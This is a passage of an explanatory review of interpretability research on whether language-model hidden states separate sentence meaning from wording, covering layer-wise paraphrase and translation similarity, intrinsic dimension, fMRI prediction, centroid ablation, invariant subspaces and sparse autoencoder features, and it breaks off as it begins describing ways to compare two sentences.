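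The high scores for twins also have different explanations at different depths. In the first layers, twins can probably match without any grammatical analysis, because nouns tend to have starting vectors similar to those of other nouns, verbs to those of other verbs, and concatenation keeps the vectors in order. In the central layers, twins still match after attention has mixed information across tokens, so the layers that bring paraphrases together have not discarded sentence structure.

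In Gemma3-12b, paraphrase similarity peaks much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7b, then dips to its lowest value in the network. The other two models have no such dip. Acevedo and colleagues report this difference without explaining it. Gemma3-12b was also the weakest of the three at paraphrase retrieval. A researcher who chose a middle layer of Gemma3-12b by analogy with DeepSeek-V3 might pick one in this dip.

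### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in five models with 32 layers each: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B. In four of them, the peak in intrinsic dimension starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, or relative depths of 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.5 to 0.7. Intrinsic dimension rises again near the end in all five models, but it gets as high as the first peak only in OLMo. In the two models the researchers checked, passages of 128 tokens gave nearly the same results as passages of 20 words.

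To find out what changes at the peak, they trained small neural-network probes on the last token's hidden state at every layer, using five tasks from an existing test collection.

| Task | What the probe has to predict | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls into | Starts to fall sharply around the start of the peak |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls after the first few layers and tends to recover after the peak |
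| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Close to its maximum within the peak, then mostly steady |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | The same |
| Odd man out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | The same |

The word-content task is the most direct evidence here that information about wording fades. The probe is less accurate at recovering which words occurred around the peak, and its accuracy rises again as the model prepares to output a word. But the probe used only the last token's representation, so the earlier tokens may still have held information about those words.

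The other tasks are weaker evidence about meaning than their labels suggest. Bigram shift tests grammar. A probe can solve the odd-man-out task if the vector reflects that a word is improbable in its context, which doesn't require paraphrases to have similar vectors. Accuracy on these tasks also stays high in most layers after the peak, so the peak seems to mark the depth at which the information first becomes available.

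Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern for two practical tasks, recognising whether a film review is positive and whether a comment is toxic. Linear classifiers came close to their final accuracy within the peak and stayed near it in later layers. Reviewers express approval in many ways, so some stability across wordings should help, although a classifier can already learn a lot from individual words like "awful".

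The researchers also compared each layer with the input layer. Passages that are nearest neighbours in the layers around the peak tend to be far apart in the input layer, which the researchers take as a sign of more abstract processing. But the input vector for the last token depends only on that token, so two passages are neighbours in the input layer if they end in similar words. The comparison therefore shows that the peak layers no longer group passages mainly by their last word, but it cannot show that the rest of the wording has stopped mattering.

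When two models processed the same passages, the neighbourhoods in each model's peak layers predicted those in the other's well, even though the peaks of OPT and Llama lie at different depths. This agreement may not come from meaning, because both models received identical wording.

Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak earlier. Across 15 combinations of a model and a text collection, the correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The correlation between the height of the peak and the prediction error was −0.46, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Only five models produced the 15 values, so the effective sample is smaller than 15.

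### Brain recordings

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested whether the peak is also related to brain activity. They used recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of English podcast stories in a brain scanner. For every layer, they fitted a linear model that predicts activity at each point in the brain from that layer's hidden states for the same words. Earlier studies had found that intermediate layers predict brain activity best, but had not clearly explained why.

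Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. Averaged over the brain, the correlation between dimension and prediction across layers was 0.91, 0.96 and 0.85 for OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, and 0.90 for Pythia-6.9B. It was weaker in the auditory cortex, which processes the sound of speech. The result also depends partly on how dimension is measured, since one linear measure gave correlations above 0.8 for the OPT models but −0.05 for Pythia.

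These correlations alone are not very strong evidence, because both curves rise towards the middle and fall towards the end, and any two curves of that shape correlate highly. The results from different stages of training are more persuasive. As Pythia learned, the peak in dimension moved between layers and finally settled at layer 13 of 32, which was also the best layer for predicting brain activity. The network's structure was the same at all stages, so a layer's position cannot be the whole explanation.

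In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, the hidden states at layer 17 of 24 best predicted listeners' brain responses to stories. From that layer on, the next word also became much easier to read from the hidden states. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a change from building up a description of the input to preparing the output. The change was more gradual in Pythia. But the listeners heard each story in only one wording, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether the brain responses, or the hidden states that predict them, would stay similar if the stories were paraphrased.

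### Rewritten code, parallel questions and images

Computer code allows a cleaner test than ordinary language, because a programmer can change its appearance without changing what it does. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) defines 24 rules for making such changes in Java and Python. Six change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst", and 18 add spaces that the programming language ignores. Adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changes the model's tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial".

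In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the researchers compared the hidden states at the last token of each altered stretch of code before and after the change. The cosine similarity was almost 0 at the first layer, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped at the last. This curve resembles those for paraphrases and translations. We can't conclude much from how high the similarity is in the middle layers, because crowding alone can produce high cosines between unrelated pieces of code.

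For two rules, similarity stayed low even in the middle layers. One puts a space inside empty brackets, and the other puts a space between a closing bracket and the dot after it. Of the spacing changes whose frequency Li and colleagues could measure on GitHub, these two produce the rarest code, with each variant appearing less than 0.2% as often as the normal spelling. This suggests that stability in the middle layers depends partly on whether the variant appeared often enough in the training data.

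Even at layers where the hidden states of two paraphrases are very similar, they contain information about how the wording changed. Li and colleagues subtracted the hidden state before a code rewrite from the one after it. At a middle layer, where the two states had become more alike, the differences formed clearly distinguishable groups for different types of rewrite.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, also compared translations, using the same 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset in five languages. They plotted the last-token vectors of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The languages formed separate clouds in the early layers, moved together in the middle layers and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean did not fully join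 the others even in the middle. Neighbourhood overlap with English, calculated from the whole vectors, also peaked in the middle layers.

Tezuka and Inoue then scored every neuron in layers 1 to 20 by how far it moves a sentence's hidden state towards the average position of English and the other language. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, in proportion to its activation. Translation pairs are normally more similar than unrelated sentences in two languages, but this difference shrank sharply when they switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

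This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence that these neurons play a causal role than any of the layer curves. But the random neurons are a weak control, because the selected neurons have large effects on the hidden state by definition. Switching off 1,000 equally influential neurons with some other function might also have disrupted the match.

Results from image models suggest why the best layers lie in the middle. Acevedo and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of photographs that show the same kind of object. In ImageGPT, which learned to predict an image piece by piece as a language model predicts words, the Information Imbalance was lowest at a relative depth of 0.42. In DinoV2, which learned to match its output for different versions of the same image, it kept falling until the last layer. The central position may therefore come from training on prediction, which forces the last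 layers to return to concrete details. This explanation is tentative because the two models also differ in other ways.

A photograph and its caption are an extreme case of a change in form because they share no words. At a relative depth of about 0.6 in DeepSeek-V3, caption vectors predicted the neighbourhoods of DinoV2's photograph vectors with an imbalance of only 0.10, compared with 0.30 in the other direction. Many neighbours could match just because pictures of dogs lie near other pictures of dogs, so this doesn't show that the vectors also match on who is doing what.

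### Do the studies pick out the same layers?

They pick out overlapping regions, but not a single layer. The table lists the results with an approximate position.

| What the researchers measured | Model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Best match between translations | DeepSeek-V3 | About 0.6 |
| Best match between translations | Llama 3.1-8b | About 0.6 |
| Peak in intrinsic dimension | Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia | 0.2 to 0.6 |
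| Peak in intrinsic dimension | OPT-6.7B | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Best prediction of brain activity | Pythia-6.9B | 0.4 |
| Best prediction of brain activity | OPT-1.3b | 0.7 |

In the Llama models, which allow the closest comparison, translations match best at about the depth where the peak in intrinsic dimension ends, so the layer with the highest dimension probably comes before the layer with the best match. This order makes sense if the network first extracts a sentence's content and then needs more layers to reduce the influence of its form. It could also result from the methods, since the dimension estimates use the last token of arbitrary passages, while the translation scores average over many tokens of complete sentences.

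Part of the variation between models seems to be systematic. In the translation data, the best layer moved towards the input as models grew. Cheng and Antonello saw a similar shift for brain prediction in larger and more fully trained models, and Cheng and colleagues found that models that predict text better peak earlier. Models of similar size can still differ a great deal, as OPT and Gemma3-12b show. A relative depth of 0.5 or 0.6 is a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar model, but finding the best layer requires measurements on that model.

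The best layer also depends on the purpose. For paraphrase similarity in DeepSeek-V3, almost any layer from the middle to the second-last works. Someone who wants as little information as possible about the exact words has a reason to prefer the layer where dimension peaks, because the word-content probe's performance tends to recover after that layer.

### What short, machine-written paraphrases leave untested

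The paraphrase curves come from a narrow kind of English, because Acevedo and colleagues asked for short sentences with no questions, commands or proper names. Most current models have to process paragraphs, in which "she" may refer to someone mentioned three sentences earlier and a paraphrase may split one sentence into two. The researchers leave the effect of sentence length for further work, since it could also change how well averaging and concatenation perform. The last three tokens cover a large part of an eight-word sentence but very little of a page.

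The paraphrases were produced under instructions to change vocabulary and sentence structure, but people also rephrase using what they know about the situation. "The shop shuts at five" and "You can't buy anything there after five" convey nearly the same thing, but no rule of grammar turns one into the other. A model could give similar representations to all paraphrases of the same sentence in the dataset and still fail to do so for pairs like this.

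The translated novels avoid some of these limits, but well-known novels may appear in a model's training data in several languages. Two versions of a famous passage could then match well partly because the model was trained on the book. New texts, translated after the model's training ended, would rule this out.

Neither dataset pairs sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning, so the curves do not show whether the representations of "The guard opened the gate" and "The guard never opened the gate" move apart in the central layers. If they stayed close, those layers would be representing a sentence's topic more than the claim it expresses.

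## Can meaning be separated from wording within a layer?

Meaning can be only partly separated from wording within a layer. In the central layers, researchers can estimate and remove directions that hold some of what a sentence vector shares with its paraphrases, and removing them seems to leave information about grammar mostly intact. But these directions account for less than half of the vector and usually differ from sentence to sentence, and the rest of the vector still contains some of the meaning.

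Researchers first have to decide which part of a vector counts as meaning. To do this, they have used translations, contrasts between paraphrases and other sentences, and human ratings of similarity. Other methods search for recurring features without such evidence, but researchers then have to work out what the features represent.

### Estimating meaning by averaging translations

A sentence and its translations have the same meaning in different words. Averaging the translations' vectors should therefore keep what the vectors share and blur what is specific to each language. Acevedo and colleagues (2026) computed this average, which they call the semantic centroid, for each English sentence from six translations, leaving out the sentence itself and its English paraphrase. They also computed a syntactic centroid, the average of the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of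 speech but different meanings.

To remove the estimated meaning from a sentence vector X, they subtract the part of X that points along the centroid T:

X′ = X − (X · T / |T|²) T

If X = (3, 4) and T = (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and |T|² is 4, so the method subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from X and leaves (0, 4). The squared length falls from 25 to 16, a loss of 36%. Only the direction of T matters, so T = (4, 0) would give the same result.

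Subtracting T itself would be simpler, but it can create artificial similarity. Suppose a sentence and its paraphrase have the vectors (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), and T is (4, 0, 0). Neither vector has a component along T, so the formula changes nothing and their cosine stays at 0. Subtracting T from both gives (−4, 4, 0) and (−4, 0, 4), which have a cosine of 0.5. Acevedo and colleagues saw a strong effect of this kind when they subtracted the vectors of Spanish translations directly.

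### What goes missing with the centroid

Acevedo and colleagues measured the effect in DeepSeek-V3 with two tests. The first is paraphrase retrieval, again scored by recall at 3. The second is a linear classifier that predicts which of the 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence has. They trained it on the syntax twins and tested it on the original sentences. The table gives the best value across layers.

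| Component removed | Grammar classification | Paraphrase recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Without the semantic centroid, recall also fell from 0.91 to 0.66 in Qwen2-7b and from 0.55 to 0.42 in Gemma3-12b. The centroid contains no English sentences, so these drops are good evidence that some of the content a sentence shares with its translations is also in its English paraphrase. However, 0.66 is hundreds of times better than guessing, so much of the information needed to recognise a paraphrase lies outside this one direction.

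The unchanged grammar score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come from an early layer, where the semantic component is small and there is little to remove. Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the tokens for retrieval but concatenated them for the grammar classifier, and the semantic component is smaller in concatenated vectors. The similarity between sentences and their syntax twins, which they measured at every layer, is better evidence. It stayed largely intact when they removed the semantic centroids, and removing random semantic centroids had about the same effect.

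The fall in grammar classification accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10 was almost inevitable. A linear classifier scores each grammatical pattern roughly by how far the vector points towards the average for that pattern. Removing the syntactic centroid, which is the average for the correct pattern, takes away that component and mostly leaves the others in place, so the classifier picks a wrong pattern. In Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, accuracy fell to 0.01, about chance for 96 patterns.

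But the ablated vector still contains information about grammar. Someone with all 96 centroids could find the correct one, because it is exactly perpendicular to the ablated vector. A classifier trained on ablated vectors would show how much of this information a probe can still recover, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The random controls also have a weakness, because a random centroid usually points in a different direction from the sentence vector, so removing it takes away less of the vector. Part of the difference in results between removing the correct centroid and removing a random one could come from the amount removed. A control that removed an equal share of the squared length would settle this.

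### Why retrieval improves while neighbourhoods get worse

Removing the syntactic centroid raised recall from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek-V3, from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7b and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12b. These are single runs, but the increases in DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma3-12b are probably too large to be sampling error. But removing the centroid also lowered the neighbourhood similarity between sentences and paraphrases, especially in the central layers.

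The increase in recall makes sense because ChatGPT was instructed to give each paraphrase a different structure from the original. The grammatical part of a sentence's vector therefore does little to identify that sentence's paraphrase, and it makes the sentence more similar to unrelated paraphrases that happen to share its structure. Removing this part reduces the number of false matches.

Some of the neighbourhood similarity may come from grammar, if ChatGPT rewrote sentences of one type in similar ways. The ablation would remove that part. It also removes a different direction from each grammatical group, which changes the distances between groups. This matters less for retrieval, because retrieval compares each original only with the paraphrases, not with other originals.

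Acevedo and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that removing syntax also removes information relevant to meaning, such as the position of each noun relative to the verb. This could be true even though recall improved, because the dataset has no role-swapped sentences. A vector that no longer encodes who did what to whom could still match the right paraphrase by its topic. Adding "The man bit the dog" to the candidates for "The dog bit the man" would test whether the ablation removes this information.

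### How much of the vector the centroids explain

Removing one centroid reduces the sentence vector's squared length by a share equal to the squared cosine between the vector and the centroid. In the example above, the cosine is 0.6, so the share is 0.36. Acevedo and colleagues calculated this share for both kinds of centroid, after subtracting the average sentence vector and correcting for overlap between the centroids. Together, the two kinds account for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. Grammar has the larger share in the first layers and meaning in the central ones.

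The other 60% or more may include further information about grammar and meaning, because each centroid is only one direction and a simple average. The researchers think this is likely. They also think sentence vectors may contain a lot of information that is not strictly linguistic. Using more translations would probably not help much, since centroids from four languages worked about as well as those from six.

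In saved versions of Pythia-6.9b, the syntactic centroids captured up to about half of the squared length very early in training, while the semantic share grew gradually and later. Acevedo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the model encodes grammar and meaning separately. But the semantic centroids come from translations into languages such as Arabic and Chinese, which Pythia does not officially support, and the researchers assume that its mostly English training data contained enough text in other languages. The late rise could partly reflect when Pythia learned to process those languages, rather than when it learned to represent the meaning of English sentences.

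### Comparing changes of wording with changes of meaning

Dasgupta and colleagues use examples of both kinds of change to find invariant directions, which stay stable under rewording but not under a change of meaning. They start from one sentence, the anchor, and write paraphrases and sentences with other meanings. For each of these variants, they calculate the difference Δz between its last-token hidden state and the anchor's. They then average the matrices Δz Δzᵀ over the paraphrases to get S_sp, and over the changes of meaning to get S_sc. For a direction v of length 1, the average squared movement along v is vᵀS_sp v under rewording and vᵀS_sc v under a change of meaning. The best direction has the highest ratio of the two:

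λ(v) = vᵀS_sc v / vᵀ(S_sp + εI)v

Here I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. At the maximum, the derivative of the ratio with respect to v is zero. This derivative is proportional to S_sc v − λ(S_sp + εI)v, so the best direction satisfies

S_sc v = λ (S_sp + εI) v

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem with several solutions, each a direction with its own λ. Dasgupta and colleagues usually keep the 32 directions with the highest λ. These span the invariant subspace, and everything outside it is the leftover.

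Suppose there are only two directions, with S_sp = diag(4, 0.25), S_sc = diag(5, 4) and ε = 0. The first direction has a ratio of 5 / 4 = 1.25, and the second has a ratio of 4 / 0.25 = 16. The second direction has the higher ratio because rewording barely moves the vector along it, even though a change of meaning also moves the vector less along it than along the first.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions with the most variation overall, would choose the first direction. Contrastive PCA, a variant, subtracts one kind of variation from the other instead of dividing, using S_sc − αS_sp, so its choice depends on α. The first direction scores higher at α = 0.1 (4.6 versus about 3.98), and the second scores higher at α = 1 (3.75 versus 1).

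The dataset has 1,400 anchors from 13 subject areas. Each anchor has 20 paraphrases, plus 10 variants that change a detail and 10 that change the topic, which makes 57,400 sentences in all. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" The changed versions include "What is the national currency of France?" and "What is the longest river in South America?" The researchers used half of each anchor's variants to find the directions and the other half to test them. They ran the method on nine instruction-tuned or chat models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

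### Can ten variants determine 32 directions?

Twenty changes of meaning are too few to determine 32 directions that separate meaning from wording, and the split leaves only ten. S_sc is then an average over ten difference vectors, which span at most ten directions, so at most ten solutions can have a λ above zero. The other 22 directions are perpendicular to every change of meaning in the sample, and nothing in the data favors them over thousands of others.

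The ten paraphrases cause a similar problem in the denominator. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, they leave at least 4,086 directions in which S_sp is zero and only ε remains. The paper gives 0.0001 as an example value for ε. If a change of meaning moves the vector by a squared distance of 0.01 in such a direction, λ is 100, compared with 16 in the example. A direction can rank highly because none of the ten paraphrases moved the vector along it, even though an eleventh might.

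Dasgupta and colleagues tested the directions by measuring what share of the squared displacement between two groups' average vectors lies outside the invariant subspace. If the displacement in the two-direction example is (1, 7) and the subspace is the second direction, this share is 1 / (1 + 49) = 0.02. For representative groups, they report shares between 0.011 and 0.023 across the nine models. They conclude that differences in meaning lie almost entirely within the subspace.

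The share is just as low in early layers, where other experiments found that paraphrases had little in common. For Llama, it was 0.0025 at layer 1 and 0.0085 at layer 15. A low share therefore does not show that the model has separated meaning from wording. The displacement between a group about cats and one about France is also mainly a difference in topic.

The reported comparison with PCA is hard to reconcile with the published method, unless the researchers fitted PCA to different sentences or used fewer components. PCA with 32 components, fitted to an anchor and its twenty variants, covers every direction in which these 21 sentences differ. The ten directions that the eigenvalue method can estimate lie within that space, so PCA should capture at least as much of the displacement as they do. But in a layer-by-layer comparison of five models, PCA left between 0.26 and 0.73 of the displacement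 outside its subspace from layer 1 on, while the eigenvalue method left less than 0.014. The eigenvalue method's other 22 directions are arbitrary and would capture only about half a percent of a random displacement, far too little to explain the gap.

### Swapping parts of the hidden state

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the subspace affects the model's predictions. They replaced the invariant part of the anchor's hidden state with the same part from another sentence, the donor, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. They repeated the test with the leftover. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

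| Donor | KL, invariant part swapped | KL, leftover swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.360 | 0.114 |
| Sentence from another group | 0.986 | 0.072 |

All nine models had the same pattern for the invariant part, with values of 0.034 to 0.052 for paraphrases and 0.337 to 0.427 for a different meaning in the same group. Keeping 1, 10 or 32 directions gave nearly the same curves, so the arbitrary directions do not cause this result. A single direction per group seems to account for most of it.

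The swaps were not matched in size, which could explain much of the pattern. The method chooses directions along which paraphrases move the vector little and changes of meaning move it a lot. A swap with a paraphrase therefore changes the hidden state much less than a swap with a different meaning does. In the two-direction example, the typical movement along the second direction is 0.5 for paraphrases and 2 for changes of meaning.

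For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so we would expect a ratio of 16, the value of λ. The ratio in the table is 9. Even a direction with no special role in the model could produce such a difference, as long as moving along it affects the output.

The same objection applies to the comparison between the invariant part and the leftover. If about 1% of the displacement between groups lies in the leftover, swapping the invariant part moves the vector roughly ten times as far as swapping the leftover does. The paper includes no swaps of equal size along random or PCA directions. The researchers did run the swaps on sentences they had not used to find the directions, so the results show that the estimated directions carry over to new variants of the same anchor.

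The effect also depends heavily on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama-3-8B, swapping in a different meaning gave a KL divergence of only 0.0009, and swapping in a paraphrase gave 0.00004. The ratio was about 24, compared with only about 3 at layer 3 of Gemma-7B.

When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the leftover, the effects of paraphrases and changes of meaning grew at similar rates with depth, with no consistent gap between them. They conclude that the leftover probably mixes wording with some remaining meaning, and that their method finds the dominant directions but doesn't cleanly separate meaning from wording.

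These swaps alone can't prove that the leftover contains meaning, since changing a question to an instruction can also alter the next word. But it very likely does, because the researchers can only find directions for the ten changes of meaning they try. If none of the ten is a negation, the difference between "The guard opened the gate" and "The guard never opened the gate" may remain mostly in the leftover.

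They built an extra test set with negations, role reversals and changed quantifiers, but for these sentences they report only the share of displacement outside the subspace. Swaps with these sentences would be a much harder test than swaps between questions about languages and rivers.

### Projections fitted to human ratings

An older method uses human judgements to decide which sentences are similar. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, used sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 (unrelated in meaning) to 5 (equivalent). They converted each rating into a difference l between 0 and 1, and trained a matrix M to minimise

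(|Mr₁ − Mr₂| − l)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two sentence vectors. The matrix projects the vectors into a smaller space, where distances should match the human ratings. The number of rows in M sets the number of dimensions, and the researchers tried powers of two from 2 to 512 as well as the full size.

The projections helped a great deal. The table gives the best rank correlations between distances and ratings in their layer-by-layer results.

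| Model | Without projection | With projection | Dimensions at the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64 or 128 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 |

In Llama 7B, the best values came from around layer 11 of 32, followed by a dip and a second peak of 0.57 at the last layer. GPT-2 large and the 30-billion-parameter OPT did best at the last layer. These results only partly match the paraphrase and translation results, which were best in the middle of the network. The fitted projection may explain the difference, because it can pick out similarity information even where other information dominates the vector.

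Using a larger matrix lowered the correlation at layer 11 of Llama 7B, from 0.58 with 16 dimensions to 0.29 with 4,096. The larger matrix can represent anything the smaller one can, so the drop must come from the difficulty of fitting so many values to a small dataset. The drop therefore does not show that the information occupies only 16 dimensions.

The ratings are a direct measure of meaning, but sentences that people rate as similar also tend to share words. Nikolaev and Padó did not compare their projections with a simple count of shared words, and they mention word-level effects as an open problem.

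Their second experiment suggests that these effects are large. The projection had to place a statement closer to a sentence that follows from it than to one that contradicts it, so guessing would score 0.5. On SNLI, a standard dataset, BERT and similar models already reached about 0.93 in their lower layers, where the vectors still depend heavily on individual words. On ANLI, whose sentences people wrote to mislead language models, no model scored above 0.70.

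### Features shared across languages

Another approach is to break vectors into many small components and check which stay the same across wordings. Independent component analysis (ICA), originally a way to separate the voices in a mixed sound recording, finds directions along which the distribution of values differs as much as possible from a bell curve. Most words would have a value near zero along such a direction, and a few would have a large one.

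In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to hidden states from Llama 3. They put each of 250,000 words into a short phrase, took the last hidden state at layer 8, and reduced the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions before running ICA. They then recorded which components were strongly present for each word, and used GPT-4o to name the components from example words.

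In the 70-billion-parameter model, one ICA component groups words about musical instruments in several languages. "Guitarra" belongs to this component and to another that seems to group Spanish words, so the word's topic and language are partly separate. Of the model's 512 components, more than 20 correspond to particular languages and more than 10 group words by their first or last letters, so some components reflect wording.

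Musil and Mareček tested neither sentences nor paraphrases. They also say that their approach does not solve the problem of distinguishing "the cat licks the dog" from "the dog licks the cat". A plain list of the features present would be the same for both.

Sparse autoencoders are now the more common tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

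x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength. Most of the strengths are zero for any input, which makes it easier to see what each feature responds to.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept, such as tense or number, in each language, and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same concept, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

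They also removed features and measured how well the probes still worked. For Llama 3, removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a small set of shared features. A large drop is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on the same probes. They also used the features to change grammar in the model's translations, which is evidence that the features affect more than the probes.

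These features concern grammar more than the meaning of whole sentences. Whether a sentence is about one dog or several is part of its meaning, but the grammatical gender of the word for "table" is not. Brinkmann and colleagues show that some features do not depend on the language of the text, which is necessary for a language-independent representation of meaning but far from enough.

A feature has to combine a word with its role to represent who did what to whom. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares the features of sparse autoencoders for sentence vectors with known pairs of a word and a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. Autoencoders with extra training to match these pairs matched them well. Ordinary autoencoders rebuilt the vectors accurately, but their features matched the pairs less closely.

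Even a feature that perfectly matched a word's grammatical role would not be paraphrase-invariant. A feature for "dog as subject" distinguishes "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog", but it is inactive in "The man was bitten by the dog", which means the same as the first sentence. To stay active in both, a feature would have to represent the dog as the one who bites.

### Do sparse features survive a paraphrase?

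Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on a sentence is also active on its paraphrase.

In layer 8 of GPT-2, features that are active on at least half of all inputs had a sensitivity of 0.998 in a small autoencoder and 0.956 in a large one. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, had a sensitivity of 0.650 in the small autoencoder and 0.585 in the large one.

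A feature that switches on at random for 95% of inputs has a sensitivity of 0.95, although it has nothing to do with meaning, so the high scores of common features are unremarkable. A random feature that is active on 5% of inputs would score only 0.05. A score of 0.585 is therefore strong evidence that rare features respond to something that paraphrases share, though this could still be a word that both versions contain.

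The larger autoencoder had four times as many features and a higher k. When Huang and colleagues varied the two separately, the number of features made little difference. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, although the autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states more accurately.

Many rare features drop out under paraphrase because they are only just among the top k. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by 0.02, the third feature takes its place, although the hidden state has hardly changed. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it only 0.6%. Training the autoencoder to keep a sentence's features ranked above their close competitors on the paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points on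 new texts.

When a feature disappears under paraphrase, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder's cutoff rather than the language model. Huang and colleagues add that some rare features may represent particular words or constructions. These features should disappear when a paraphrase removes those words or constructions.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B with different seeds. Only 30% of their features had a close counterpart in the other. Someone who finds a paraphrase-invariant feature should therefore check that it reappears with a different seed before treating it as part of the language model.

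## Do separate sentence vectors show whether two sentences mean the same?

Separate sentence vectors show fairly reliably whether two sentences are about the same thing, but they are much worse at showing whether two sentences with nearly the same words have the same meaning. The strongest case against them is a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Deng. Deng argues that a model works out whether two sentences mean the same only when it processes them together, and that sameness of meaning is not a property of separately computed vectors. The results are good evidence against using cosine similarity as a test of meaning, but weaker evidence about what the vectors contain, because one of the main probes could not have succeeded even with perfect vectors.

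### Sentence pairs with nearly the same words

Counting shared words is enough to get a good score on many paraphrase datasets. It is not enough on *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), where the sentences in each pair share almost all their words whether or not they are paraphrases. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe different journeys. *Cross-lingual paraphrase identification* (2024) gives an example about leaves that are 1.5 to 4 mm long and 0.2 to 0.7 mm wide. Giving the width first keeps the meaning the same, but swapping "long" and "wide" changes it.

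Zhang and colleagues made their pairs in two ways. They swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence, keeping only results that a language model scored as natural. They also translated sentences into German and back, which changes the word order and a few of the words. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. For sentences from Wikipedia, 88% of the swapped pairs were not paraphrases, while 95% of the back-translated pairs were. A classifier could therefore often predict the label by detecting how a pair was made instead of comparing the meanings. The researchers weakened this cue by also pairing swapped sentences with back-translated ones.

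In 2019, a version of BERT trained on duplicate questions from Quora had an accuracy of 90.5% on ordinary question pairs, but only 33.5% on pairs in the PAWS dataset made from such questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. Adding roughly 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on them to 85%.

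For *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had professionals translate about 4,000 of the Wikipedia pairs into six languages. Their best model was marked wrong on 32 test pairs in all six languages and English, and the researchers found that some of those pairs had incorrect labels. A method that judged every pair correctly would therefore still score below 100%.

Deng used the English and Chinese pairs and, as another safeguard, selected pairs so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had almost the same average lexical overlap. In the English test set, overlap alone gives an AUC of about 0.47 to 0.55, close to chance.

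### Four ways to compare two sentences

Let h₁ and h₂ be the last-token hidden states of two sentences that the model has processed separately. Deng compared four methods:

- *Cosine* uses the angle between h₁ and h₂, without any training.
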